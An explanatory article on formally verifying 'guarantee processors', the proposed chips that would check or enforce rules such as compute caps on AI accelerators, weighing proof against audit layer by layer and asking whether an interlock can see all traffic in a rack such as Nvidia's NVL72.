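# Formally verified guarantee processors for AI chips

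## Guarantee processors and formal verification: the background

A guarantee processor is a proposed auxiliary chip that would check or enforce rules on how the owner of an AI accelerator uses it. The processor would sit beside the accelerator, which is the chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. A secure enclosure around the two chips would show tampering or react to it. The combination is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

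The proposal addresses distrust between rivals. Suppose two governments agree that nobody on their territory will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Each wants evidence that the other is complying, but neither wants foreign inspectors in its laboratories. An inspector trusted by both sides could examine everything and disclose only whether the limit was kept, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think such an inspector would be extremely hard to find. They propose using hardware instead. The chip would have access to the details but release only a signed statement, for example that a certain model took less than a stated amount of computation to train.

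A guarantee processor is useful only to the extent that both sides trust it. One way to build that trust is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design or program meets a written specification. The method has worked on real software, but guarantee processors face an unusual threat because the chip's owner has the strongest motive to defeat it.

### Accelerators and their firmware

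The most common accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are fast because they do many multiplications and additions at once. A single multiplication or addition of numbers that can have a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of FLOPs.

No single chip could finish a large training run in a useful time, so developers link thousands. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites two published cases. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model over 56 days on 2,048 H800s, which have about half the H100's bandwidth between chips. Meta's run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Such failures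 would complicate any plan to seal the chips in an enclosure that nobody may open.

Few firms can supply chips in these numbers. According to Petrie and Aarne, in early 2025 Nvidia designed most of the accelerators in use and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, though AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei had competing designs. A rule built into the chips at this concentrated stage of the supply chain would cover most large training runs. The number of chips also makes cheating harder. *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), a call for research proposals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, assumes that a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips, so a developer who wanted to evade a limit by physical means would have to defeat the guarantee tens of thousands of times. But a thief who wants a copy of a trained model may need to break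 only one device.

Several components on an accelerator board run their own firmware, the code that controls a device's basic functions. Whoever controls the firmware largely controls the device, so manufacturers protect it with Secure Boot. The manufacturer computes a short digest, or hash, of the firmware and signs it with a private key. The chip carries the matching public key. When the chip powers on, a small program fixed in it recomputes the hash, uses the public key to check the signature against that hash, and starts the firmware only if the check succeeds. Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so chips with rollback protection also store a version number in secure memory and refuse firmware that is too old.

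A signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since, but it is not evidence that the code is correct.

### How the parts work together

A cap on the FLOPs used to produce a model illustrates how the design works. Data and instructions for the accelerator first pass through the interlock, a component on the data path that lets the guarantee processor read or block them. The guarantee processor counts the FLOPs that went into each intermediate result. When a result moves to another accelerator, a signed record of the count, which Petrie and colleagues call a receipt, is sent with it. At the end of the run, the guarantee processors combine the receipts into a single claim that the model took fewer than a stated number of FLOPs. The owner can give that claim to a regulator or a foreign government and keep everything else private. A device configured for enforcement would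 also refuse any operation that would take the total over the cap.

The guarantee processor is a general-purpose processor, much smaller than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the total. Its small size is an advantage because outsiders can audit a simple design more easily than an entire accelerator, and the maker can publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

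The enclosure keeps the owner's tools away from both chips. A milder version shows afterwards that someone has broken in, while a stricter one responds at once by wiping the secret keys and perhaps permanently disabling the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely.

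Rules will need to change, so the guarantee processor must accept new firmware. It would install an update only with valid signatures from *k* of *n* named parties, such as any five of seven governments. An owner might ignore an unwelcome update, so the processor could require a fresh update or licence every few months and block the accelerator if none arrived.

### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

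The original concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Two texts from August 2024 describe it. The shorter, a memo called *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, carries no authors' names. It divides the design into four layers: a secure processor, the inputs it needs to judge compliance, tamper detection with enforcement on the device, and a power source independent of any outside supply. According to the memo, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

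*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report dated 23 August 2024, examines each component in turn. It was written by James Petrie, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Nora Ammann and Dalrymple, both of ARIA. The report also describes a parallel effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, without the full security that the proposal requires. The name "guarantee processor" came later. Both 2024 texts use "secure processor", and the memo also uses "compliance processor".

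The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, expected to distribute between $1 million and $4 million for work on flexHEG components, with an application deadline of 6 October 2024. It wanted prototypes within twelve months. Grantees had to release their work as open source by default, except for things such as tamper-evident parts, which might be weaker if their designs were public. The fund's listed results include $233,000 for a joint project between Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

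ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, which gives the fullest account of the design. The parts are dated April 2025 and appeared online that June. The overview has the same four authors as the interim report, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the part on technical options. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) completes the series with a study of agreements between states. Two of the four authors gave ARIA as their affiliation in 2024, and the feasibility estimates in these texts come from the designers themselves.

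The proposals became less ambitious over time. Dalrymple envisaged a device that enforced an agreed set of rules entirely on the chip, contained no software bugs and withstood every physical attack. Nobody would then need to know who owned the chips or where they were. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues judged this probably out of reach for early versions. They argue that a chip cannot observe malicious intent and that many safety properties of AI models are not defined precisely enough to check automatically. They also found it implausible that anyone could justify trusting essentially flawless mechanisms before the technology had been widely used. They therefore accepted occasional physical inspections, along with a register of owners and locations. This affects the value of a proof, because the later design relies partly on inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services, whereas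 the original relied entirely on correct software and an unbreakable enclosure.

Two of the four, Ammann and Dalrymple, have since argued for a larger effort. Their essay *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the think tank IFP, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million, after which industry would take over development.

### What a formal proof consists of

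Formal verification needs a specification, a model of the machine and a proof checker. The kind of counter that a FLOP cap requires can illustrate all three.

The specification here is that the count never goes down. In symbols, if *c* is the count before a step and *c′* is the count after it, then *c′* ≥ *c* for every step the device can take.

The model describes what the device does. Suppose the device has one action, which adds the number of new operations, *n*, to the count, *c*. The new count is *c′* = *c* + *n*, where *n* is a non-negative whole number. Since *n* ≥ 0, adding *c* to both sides gives *c* + *n* ≥ *c*, so *c′* ≥ *c*. By induction, the same holds for any sequence of steps, so no later count can be smaller than an earlier one.

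A proof checker is a program that goes through a proof line by line and accepts it only if every line follows by the rules of logic. The proof can come from a person or another program, and neither needs to be reliable, because a sound checker rejects any faulty proof.

Testing cannot give the same assurance as the proof, which covers every value of the 96-bit counter. A tester who tried a billion values every second for a century would cover about one in 25 billion of them.

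However, it covers them only in the model, which uses whole numbers with no upper limit, while a register on a chip has a maximum value. When a 64-bit register at its maximum, 2⁶⁴ − 1, receives one more operation, it typically returns to zero, so the count goes down after all. At 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, Petrie and Aarne's figure for the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, the register would overflow after about two hours and 35 minutes. A more faithful model reveals the fault, since anyone who tried to prove the property for a real register would get stuck at the maximum value. The designer would then have to make the counter stop there, or prove that no device could run long enough to reach it. Petrie and Aarne suggest 12 bytes for the count, or 96 bits, which would last more than a million years at the same speed.

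Proofs about hardware usually use the chip's register-transfer level (RTL) description as their model. This description is code in a hardware language, from which software tools generate the chip's circuits. A proof about the RTL does not show that the manufactured chip matches it.

A specification can also be flawed. If it requires only that a counter never go down, a counter stuck at zero meets it but is useless. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known proofs in computing, caution that a formal proof establishes exactly what someone stated, which may not be what they meant or wanted.

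### Three meanings of "verification"

Petrie and colleagues describe "verification mechanisms" that let a chip's user make claims about its use that another party can check, and they rarely use "verification" to mean a proof of this kind. Ammann and Dalrymple likewise explain "verify" as producing highly reliable evidence about a claim. In both cases, the purpose is to check whether somebody followed the rules.

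Chip makers use "verification" in a third sense, to mean checking a design before manufacture. Their engineers simulate the design on large sets of test cases and compare the results with what they intended. Formal proof is at most a part of this work. Petrie and Aarne come close to this usage when they ask for a finished guarantee processor to be "tested to verify readiness for real-world deployment". In *Verification and seL4* (2023), Gernot Heiser, one of the creators of seL4, distinguishes formal verification, which he describes as mathematical proof, from systematic evaluation and testing, which he describes as an intensive form of quality assurance.

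A "verified guarantee processor" could thus be a chip with a proved design, a chip that has confirmed its owner's good conduct, or a chip that has passed its maker's tests. An owner who breaks every rule may still have a processor with a proved design, and a bug may cause a processor to attest to perfect compliance. The terms "formal verification", "compliance checking" and "testing" distinguish the three meanings.

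### What a proof leaves on trust

Every security claim depends on a set of parts that must all work correctly, which engineers call the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means only "depended upon". A part belongs to the set if its failure could break the claim, whether or not anyone has proved the part correct.

The proof of seL4 shows how many assumptions can remain after formal verification. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code behaves as an abstract specification prescribes, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. The proofs now extend to the binary code that the processor runs, on two families of processors, so they no longer depend on the compiler. The seL4 developers still list assumptions about assembly code (about 340 lines in the ARM version), boot code, the machine interface, the hardware and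 direct memory access, by which devices read and write memory without going through the processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the chip must behave as the model predicts, run within its operating conditions and be free from tampering.

A guarantee processor requires trust in a larger set of things. For example, the claim that a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOPs depends on the guarantee processor's circuits, firmware and boot code, on the interlock, and on whatever supplies the raw count, which may be a performance counter inside the untrusted accelerator. The signing keys must also have stayed secret, the enclosure must have stayed intact, the factory must have built the published design, and the parties who approve updates must not have signed a bad one. A proof about the firmware replaces trust in that code with trust in a specification, a model and a checker,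 which people can examine more closely, but it leaves the other dependencies unchanged.

In most uses of formal verification, whoever relies on the proof also wants the machine to work. The operator of an aircraft that runs a verified kernel, for example, wants to keep the hardware cool, correctly powered and intact. The proof for a guarantee processor is meant to reassure a regulator or a foreign government, but the chip sits in the data centre of an owner who may not share their interest in keeping it working correctly. The owner controls the power supply, the temperature and physical access, and may employ people with laboratory equipment. The theorem remains true whatever the owner does, but it applies only to a machine that satisfies its assumptions, so the guarantee depends on which of those assumptions the owner can break.

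## Which layers the design reports propose to verify

The designers of flexHEG want all parties to be able to inspect the guarantee processor, but they rarely ask anyone to prove it correct. Petrie and Aarne set 25 requirements for the complete system. Three concern trust: the device must contain no backdoor for surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaw, and third parties must be able to confirm that it works as expected. None of the 25 requires a formal proof. The designers rely mainly on open-source publication, which lets outsiders read the design, attack it and compare it with samples of the finished chip.

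They do mention formal verification, but only in brief remarks, and they expect different things of it in different places.

### What the designers write about formal proof

In the interim report of August 2024, Petrie and colleagues ask for a processor without exploitable flaws or leftover debugging logic, and add in a footnote that formal verification "may be useful here". They mention it again when assessing how well the design would resist attacks that involve no physical tampering. They write that this depends on the implementation, but that red-teaming, formal verification and bug bounties "can help identify flaws". Red-teaming means asking specialists to attack a system, and a bug bounty rewards outsiders who report a flaw. Both methods find bugs one at a time. Attempting a proof also exposes bugs, as the overflowing counter showed, but a completed proof rules out every violation of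 the stated property, a use that Petrie and colleagues don't mention.

The design reports come closer to asking for proof in an appendix about abuse by third parties. The new processor would have extensive access to the accelerator, so a flaw in it could give attackers a new way in. The appendix therefore calls for the simplest possible processor design and firmware that engineers have "extremely thoroughly tested and verified". The reports do not specify whether "verified" means proof or the chip industry's usual checks.

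Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on the small processor cores in Nvidia GPUs "appears to be formally verified", citing a paper from AdaCore, a company that sells tools for such proofs. Each GPU reportedly contains between 10 and 40 of these cores, which are based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers, and could perhaps act as a guarantee processor after a firmware update.

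They do not specify which properties Nvidia proved. A proof that code never reads outside its own memory, for example, would not show that it counts FLOPs correctly. The designs are also generally proprietary, and a foreign government cannot rerun a proof about code it isn't allowed to read, so it would have to take Nvidia's word for the result. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues suggest that companies publish the source code of modules such as the GPU System Processor. This would help if the companies also published the proofs.

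Petrie and Aarne also warn that formal verification will not work for every component. A state that helps to design or manufacture the devices could plant a subtle weakness, "particularly in complex components that resist formal verification methods". Their examples are an enclosure with a hidden vulnerability to lasers and an interlock with unwanted electrical coupling between its parts. A proof about the logic would miss both flaws because it covers only the device's logical description, and the physical device would differ from that description.

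Aarne and Petrie, in their study of international agreements, draw the clearest division between layers. They think the guarantee processor's firmware, software and logical design are well suited to being checked for correctness after the design is finished, while physical defences are "much less amenable to formal verification". They conclude that an international body could probably adapt existing code and chip logic, but might have to develop the enclosure from scratch, with rival states working together and justifying each choice to one another. They name seL4 as a possible source for the logical parts, along with OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for the security component that checks a computer's firmware at start-up.

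The design reports' view of software is more convincing for auditing than for proof. Reviewers can read almost any published program, but proving a program correct is much harder if its developers did not plan for a proof. The seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind.

### Assurance layer by layer

The table roughly classifies the designers' proposals by layer. The designers do not organize them this way, so the classification is based on their remarks about each component. The table also separates what they propose from the role they give to proof, which they sometimes leave open.

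| Layer | Proposed assurance | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Negotiation, then approval by several states | None; many safety rules still lack a precise definition |
| Guarantee logic, which applies the rules | Open source and red-teaming | Possible for exact rules, such as a FLOP count |
| Firmware | Open source that owners can compile themselves; testing; signature checks at start-up | Suitable, but not a firm requirement |
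| Kernel | Possible reuse of an open project | Already exists for seL4 |
| Processor core | A simple open design, audit, and several processors that check one another | "May be useful"; the logical design is suitable |
| Manufactured chip | Supervised production, independent testing and scans of random samples | None |
| Interlock | A simple position on the data path and comparison with other measurements | Hidden electrical flaws may resist it |
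| Accelerator | Random rechecking of its results, or else plain trust in its counters | None |
| Enclosure | Joint design, red-teaming, certification and inspection | "Much less amenable" |
| Clock | Battery power and tamper sensors; otherwise plain trust | None |
| Update signers | Approval by *k* of *n* parties, and trust that fewer than *k* will approve a bad update | None for the signers, though the code that counts signatures is firmware |

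How much of the guarantee logic could be proved correct depends on how the device judges a workload. Petrie and Aarne describe one option, a classifier, which is a program that would infer from power use, memory patterns and network traffic whether a workload breaks a rule. It would sometimes flag permitted work and miss forbidden work, and a developer could keep altering a forbidden workload until it passed. An exact specification for such a program is hard to write, so red-teaming is the natural way to assess it.

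For an ambitious research project, they prefer another method, in which the developer declares each operation as it happens and the guarantee processor checks and logs the declaration. A FLOP total taken from this log has an exact definition, so engineers could try to prove that a program computes it correctly.

Petrie and Aarne raise a theoretical limit, Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. This could hamper a device that tried to judge workloads before they ran. They point out that it does not affect a log of operations the accelerator has already performed. It also does not prevent a proof of the guarantee logic, because that proof concerns one particular program, which its developers can write in a form that suits the proof.

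The check on updates is a good example of firmware that could be proved correct. Petrie and Aarne give short pseudocode for it. The program goes through the signatures on an update, ignores any signer who is not on the authorised list or has already been counted, and tests the remaining signatures against the public keys on the list. It accepts the update once *k* of them have passed. A proof could show that the program never accepts an update without valid signatures under *k* different names.

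However, the pseudocode compares only the names, not their keys. If the list contained the same key under two names, one party could count twice, and the theorem would still be true. A better specification would require *k* different keys, and one more comparison in the code would satisfy it. Even then, no proof about the code could show that *k* different governments hold those keys.

If the parties cannot agree on one processor, they could use several. Petrie and Aarne suggest three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions, with a two-thirds vote to settle disagreements. Aarne and Petrie adapt the idea to two rival blocs, each of which designs and makes its own processor to a common specification. All data passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A bloc then needs to trust only its own processor, and a third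 country needs to trust only that the blocs will not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still work if the cost of security rose from, say, 5% to 10%.

Redundancy protects against a backdoor in one processor, but not against an error in the common specification, which both processors would reproduce. The two blocs would also need to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs, which Aarne and Petrie would protect with two nested enclosures, one from each bloc. The comparison is a small, exactly defined task, so it is a good candidate for proof, but they leave its technical details out of their study.

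They also consider having each bloc build the protection for the other's chips, so that each has a reason to make it hard to defeat. This might work for the enclosure, but they reject it for the guarantee processor because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict its rival's chips.

Where the guarantee processor sits affects how much of it outsiders can check. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues favoured a separate chip, since outsiders could audit it more easily than a block inside a closed accelerator. But an attacker can reach the signals between two chips more easily than those inside one, and someone might divert accelerators from the supply chain before they received their guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne therefore see security advantages in a single chip, and suggest a dedicated block with a published design as a compromise. A proof about that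 block would not cover its connections to the rest of the accelerator.

### The work plan for the processor

Petrie and Aarne outline a programme, costing $10 million to $100 million, in which a group outside the chip companies would build a working system. They divide it into four projects and estimate the effort for each.

| Project | Estimated effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
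| Guarantee processor | 2–4 to analyse existing components; 10–40 to design a new one |
| Accurate record of the computation | About 20 for a description language and checks; about 4 for translation tools |
| Automated checking of guarantees | 4 for basic guarantees; 10 or more for advanced ones |

The estimates total about 50 to 90 person-years, with no firm upper limit, and exclude the work of combining the results. The estimate for the guarantee processor has the widest range.

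The processor team would first assess how secure and auditable existing network interface controllers are. These components connect accelerators to the wider data-centre network. The team would then design a processor block that several manufacturers could build into their own products. The block should start only signed firmware, refuse old versions, generate random numbers securely and resist voltage glitches, which are brief disturbances of the power supply. It should also run two or more processors in step and compare them, and store months of logs. Petrie and Aarne expect the project to produce a recommendation on how to use existing processors and an open-source design for the new block.

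The features and results do not include a formal specification or a proof. The skills listed are chip design and chip analysis. After the block is manufactured, the team would test it, if possible with red-teaming and an audit of its trustworthiness.

A proof would add noticeably to this effort. Klein and colleagues report that the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of C, and that nearly half of that went into tools and methods later projects could reuse. The total is twice Petrie and Aarne's lowest estimate for designing the whole processor and half their highest. The figure dates from 2009, and a team that adopted seL4 would inherit its proof, so it is only a rough guide to the work of proving new firmware correct today.

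The schedule also favours methods that need less preparation. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a major expansion of data centres, and they expected the projects to change course as the teams learned more. Each change to the design could force engineers to redo part of a proof. But a team that postpones the specification until the design is finished may find its code hard to prove correct.

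### The original vision and why the designers relaxed it

Dalrymple's original concept of a flawless device demanded far more than this plan. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues describes the device as "free of any software bugs". Testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain, so meeting that standard would come close to requiring a proof. The overview never uses the term "formal verification".

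Flawless operation was also a way to protect privacy. Governments would need no reports from the devices, and permanent limits on future rules would prevent anyone from adding a reporting requirement later. The relaxed design gives up part of that privacy, because some information has to go to an authority if a chip cannot judge compliance by itself, and inspectors need the register to find the devices.

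Petrie and colleagues also worry that states might regard a binding international set of rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and that an agreement based on such rules might be less stable than one based on compliance checking. Limits on future rules would require a formal language for rules and a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct, and the people with power over the rules might refuse to limit themselves anyway. They conclude that letting owners prove their compliance voluntarily, with no forced updates, is probably the best way to keep the spirit of the original.

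Their argument that complete trust would have to wait for widespread use is persuasive for the enclosure, because engineers learn about its weaknesses largely by attacking it. It is less persuasive for the update check, where a proof can provide strong evidence before anyone deploys a device. Their point about vague rules is harder to answer, because nobody can prove that a program detects malicious intent without first defining that intent in terms of what a chip can observe.

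The inspections in the relaxed design compensate for a weak enclosure better than for faulty software. An inspector may notice a broken seal, but if the owner has exploited a firmware bug through the device's ordinary connections, the seal will be intact and the inspector may find nothing wrong.

### Audit or proof

Audit can cover a much wider range of problems than proof. Reviewers and inspectors can look for all six types of attack that Petrie and Aarne list: exploiting firmware bugs, exploiting badly specified guarantee logic, physical tampering, backdoors from design or manufacture, secret changes to the links between clusters, and theft of the keys that authorise devices. A proof about the firmware directly addresses only the first, though it might also expose a backdoor in the code if the backdoor violated the property that the engineers set out to prove.

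Reviewers can also question the specification. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American standards, the DES cipher and the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. If it did, a program proven to follow either standard exactly would still have contained the weakness. Aarne and Petrie propose that experts from rival states demand a reason for every design choice, so that a choice with a hidden motive would stand out. They expect this patient, open process to produce more secure chips than commercial development, where companies hurry to release products and buyers can rarely judge how secure those products are.

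But Aarne and Petrie concede that reviewers may not easily spot a subtle flaw in a finished design, even a public one. Tests can also miss deliberate deception. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests. A guarantee processor could behave perfectly until it received an input that no tester had thought to try. A proof would cover that input along with every other input within its model.

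The possible damage from a software flaw strengthens the case for proof. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that openly abandons a treaty and assigns thousands of experts to search for flaws. They might be able to exploit a single flaw in the guarantee logic on every accelerator the state owned, whereas a physical attack would require work on each device. Auditors would therefore have to find every such flaw.

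Proof also suits governments that distrust one another. An audit report is only as credible as the auditors, so each government would want to send its own. Each government could instead check a published proof with a proof checker it had chosen or written itself. The governments would still have to agree that the specification described what they wanted, but the specification for a property such as "the count never goes down" would be much shorter than the whole program.

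The same advantage applies to code written by AI. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues imagine AI systems writing the compliance-checking software and other AI systems reviewing it with at least as much computing power. The reviewing systems might miss the same errors as the systems that wrote the code, or a state might have tampered with both. A sound proof checker would reject a faulty proof in either case.

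Proof and audit are therefore useful for different layers. The designers' preference for audit is reasonable for the enclosure, the interlock and the manufactured chip, but less reasonable for the start-up code and the update check. Both are small and should rarely change, and an error in either could let an owner replace the guarantee logic on every device without opening any enclosures.

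## Whether the guarantee processor can see and block everything

Even with flawless firmware, a guarantee processor would be useless if the accelerator could bypass it. Security engineers' standard way of thinking about this problem dates from a 1972 report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force worried that a user who was authorized to run programs might write one that took over the machine. The owner of an AI accelerator would be in much the same position as that user.

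*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and allows only what appears on a list of permissions. Anderson set three requirements. The system must always invoke the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

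Anderson argued that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves. His example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check stopped whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, for instance to read from a device. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely and several teams had already broken into it.

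Protection against tampering depends mostly on the enclosure, and Anderson assumed adequate physical security and working hardware. The other two requirements depend on where the guarantee processor sits and how much it has to do.

Anderson's monitor also had an easier task in one respect, because it could check each request separately. A cap on FLOPs applies to a running total, so after letting data in, the guarantee processor must track what the accelerator does with it.

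### Where the interlock could sit

If the interlock were the only way into the accelerator, as Petrie and Aarne intend, the accelerator could not receive anything without invoking the guarantee processor. The designers could then treat the accelerator as a black box, and would have less need to understand its internal workings or obtain its maker's secrets.

The interlock has four proposed positions. It could be a block on the accelerator's die (the piece of silicon that holds its circuits), a chiplet (a smaller die mounted close by), part of the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, or a separate component that relays network traffic. The interlock would have to handle much more data in some positions than in others.

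| Position | Traffic on the path, with figures for the H100 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | Up to about 3 TB/s, if it covers memory | Requires the accelerator's designer to take part |
| Chiplet near the die | Up to about 3 TB/s, if it covers memory | Space is tight, and any delay slows the accelerator's access to memory |
| Inside the memory | About 3 TB/s | Today's memory has little or no programmable logic |
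| Separate network component | 900 GB/s between linked GPUs, or 128 GB/s over PCIe | Misses whatever stays on the accelerator's side |

PCIe is the standard connection through which an accelerator's data reaches the wider network. An interlock on the memory path would have to handle about 23 times as much data as one on the PCIe path, and the accelerator would wait for it far more often.

Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the guarantee processor access to a buffer, a simple part of the path where data waits briefly, and leave the rest of the high-speed machinery to other hardware. This would help keep the processor small. Although an interlock that could only read the buffer would be easier to build, it could report a violation but not stop it. To block data, an interlock must also control when the buffer releases its contents.

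A guarantee processor on the AI chip's own die could monitor the chip most fully, but it would take the longest to reach data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, from the day the manufacturer started work. They therefore consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Data-centre operators can already replace it with another manufacturer's card, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers.

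Anderson thought retrofitting a system to make it secure was unlikely to work. The network card shows why, since the engineers who designed the rest of the system had no need to send everything through it.

### A rack of 72 GPUs

Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. According to Petrie and Aarne, each compute tray holds four GPUs, two CPUs and four network cards. NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, joins all 72 GPUs through nine switches, and the network cards connect the rack to other racks.

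An interlock in every network card would see the traffic between racks on this network. It would miss the traffic among the 72 GPUs, which travels over NVLink, and the instructions that the CPUs send to the GPUs on the same tray. By Anderson's reasoning, the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches would all become part of the security mechanism, although they are far too complex to analyze completely and their makers keep much of the design secret.

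The alternative is to treat the rack as one large device and assume the worst about what happens inside. Some rules would still work under that assumption.

A cap on very large training runs could still be enforced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites a US executive order that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, a 72-chip rack would perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need 22 years to reach that total. Blackwell chips are faster, but even at five times the speed the rack would need more than four years. Finishing in 90 days at the H100's speed would take about 90 racks, which would have to exchange data through the network cards.

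The guarantee processors could therefore assume that every rack had run at top speed since it started, and add that amount of computation to the record of any data leaving the rack. This requires only a clock, the number of chips and their maximum speed. The total would never be too low, but it would be too high whenever chips ran below top speed. If a developer's chips averaged 40% of their top speed, the record would show two and a half times the computation actually used, so the parties would have to allow for this when setting the limit.

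A limit on cluster size would also still work, in units of 72 GPUs. Petrie and colleagues describe how such a limit could work in their 2024 interim report. Chips would communicate only slowly by default. An owner who wanted a faster cluster would name its members, and the guarantee processors would confirm that they all had the same list and that the combined speed was below the limit. Traffic to anything outside the cluster would stay slow. O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, also propose using encrypted links to check which accelerators work together and to limit their number. Their mechanism could sit in network cards or switches instead of the accelerators.

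Both rules fail if the rack does not contain 72 GPUs. An owner who secretly joined two racks by NVLink would double the hidden computing power, and the network cards would not detect the connection. Only an enclosure around the rack, or inspectors who examined its cables, could rule this out.

Rules about the type of training would be much harder to enforce. For example, an agreement might ban reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, beyond some small scale. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the guarantee processor needs to see how data moves between accelerators. It would see some of that movement in a run across many racks, but in a run on a single rack it might see only the training data going in and the finished model coming out.

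Blocking has a similar gap. An interlock in the network cards could cut the rack off from others, but the GPUs could continue with any work already in their memory. An owner whose licence had expired could keep running a finished model on the rack if users could reach it by another route. The interim report also mentions blocking an accelerator by restricting its power, which would stop the work inside the rack as well.

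The NVL72 also connects to two other networks. One carries internet and storage traffic, including saved copies of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The other lets staff monitor the hardware. If the interlocks covered only the main network between racks, two groups of racks could pool their work by exchanging files through storage.

The rule determines how complete the coverage must be. A cap on training can still be enforced if a slow connection goes unmonitored, because racks need fast links to train a large model together. But a rule that keeps weights secret has to cover slow connections too, because they are fast enough to leak a model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each, a 10 MB/s connection could carry the whole model out in less than 19 hours.

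Designers could close the gap inside the rack by adding interlocks to the NVLink switches. If each GPU sent 900 GB/s, each of the nine switches would have to handle about 7.2 TB/s, 56 times the PCIe figure. Alternatively, the network card could read the GPUs' memory directly, but how useful this is depends on whether the memory's contents reach the card unaltered.

### Which measurements depend on the accelerator

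An owner who found a flaw in the accelerator's firmware might be able to make the accelerator misreport its activity. A manufacturer that sided with the owner could build in the same ability. The guarantee processor should therefore rely as little as possible on what the accelerator reports.

Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of measurement. The table orders them from the least to the most dependent on an honest accelerator.

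| Measurement | What the accelerator must do honestly | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Nothing, if the traffic passes through the interlock | Shows only what crosses that point |
| Power use | Nothing, if the sensor is separate from it | Different workloads can use similar amounts of power |
| Instructions | Carry out the instructions it receives, and no others | The interlock must be on the path that instructions take |
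| Memory reads | Supply the true contents of its memory | Parts between the memory and the reader could substitute false data |
| Performance counters | Count its own operations correctly | Outsiders may be unable to inspect the counting circuits |

The order broadly agrees with the interim report, in which Petrie and colleagues thought a guarantee processor could probably observe instructions and communications without trusting the GPU. They were unsure how far it could trust memory and usage metrics. If the GPU were too secret or complicated to check, they would at least trust the data entering and leaving the chip and the guarantee processor's own clock. The worst-case count for a rack needs little more than that data and the clock.

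Performance counters are the most convenient source for a FLOP cap because they may give the FLOP count directly, but they also depend most on the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's method for adding up FLOPs across a cluster assumes that each interlock already has an accurate local count, which they suggest taking from performance counters, the instructions or power use. A proof that the firmware adds the counts correctly would be equally valid for all three sources, but the total would be much easier to falsify if the counts came from performance counters.

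How far an interlock can trust what it reads from the accelerator's memory depends on where the interlock is. If it is on a network card, its requests pass through several components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might forge the reply. When they wrote, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects data from the computer's operator, also blocked such requests from other companies' devices. An interlock inside the memory would avoid those components but would need a new kind of memory chip. Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the main manufacturers, were trying to add processing ability to their memory chips.

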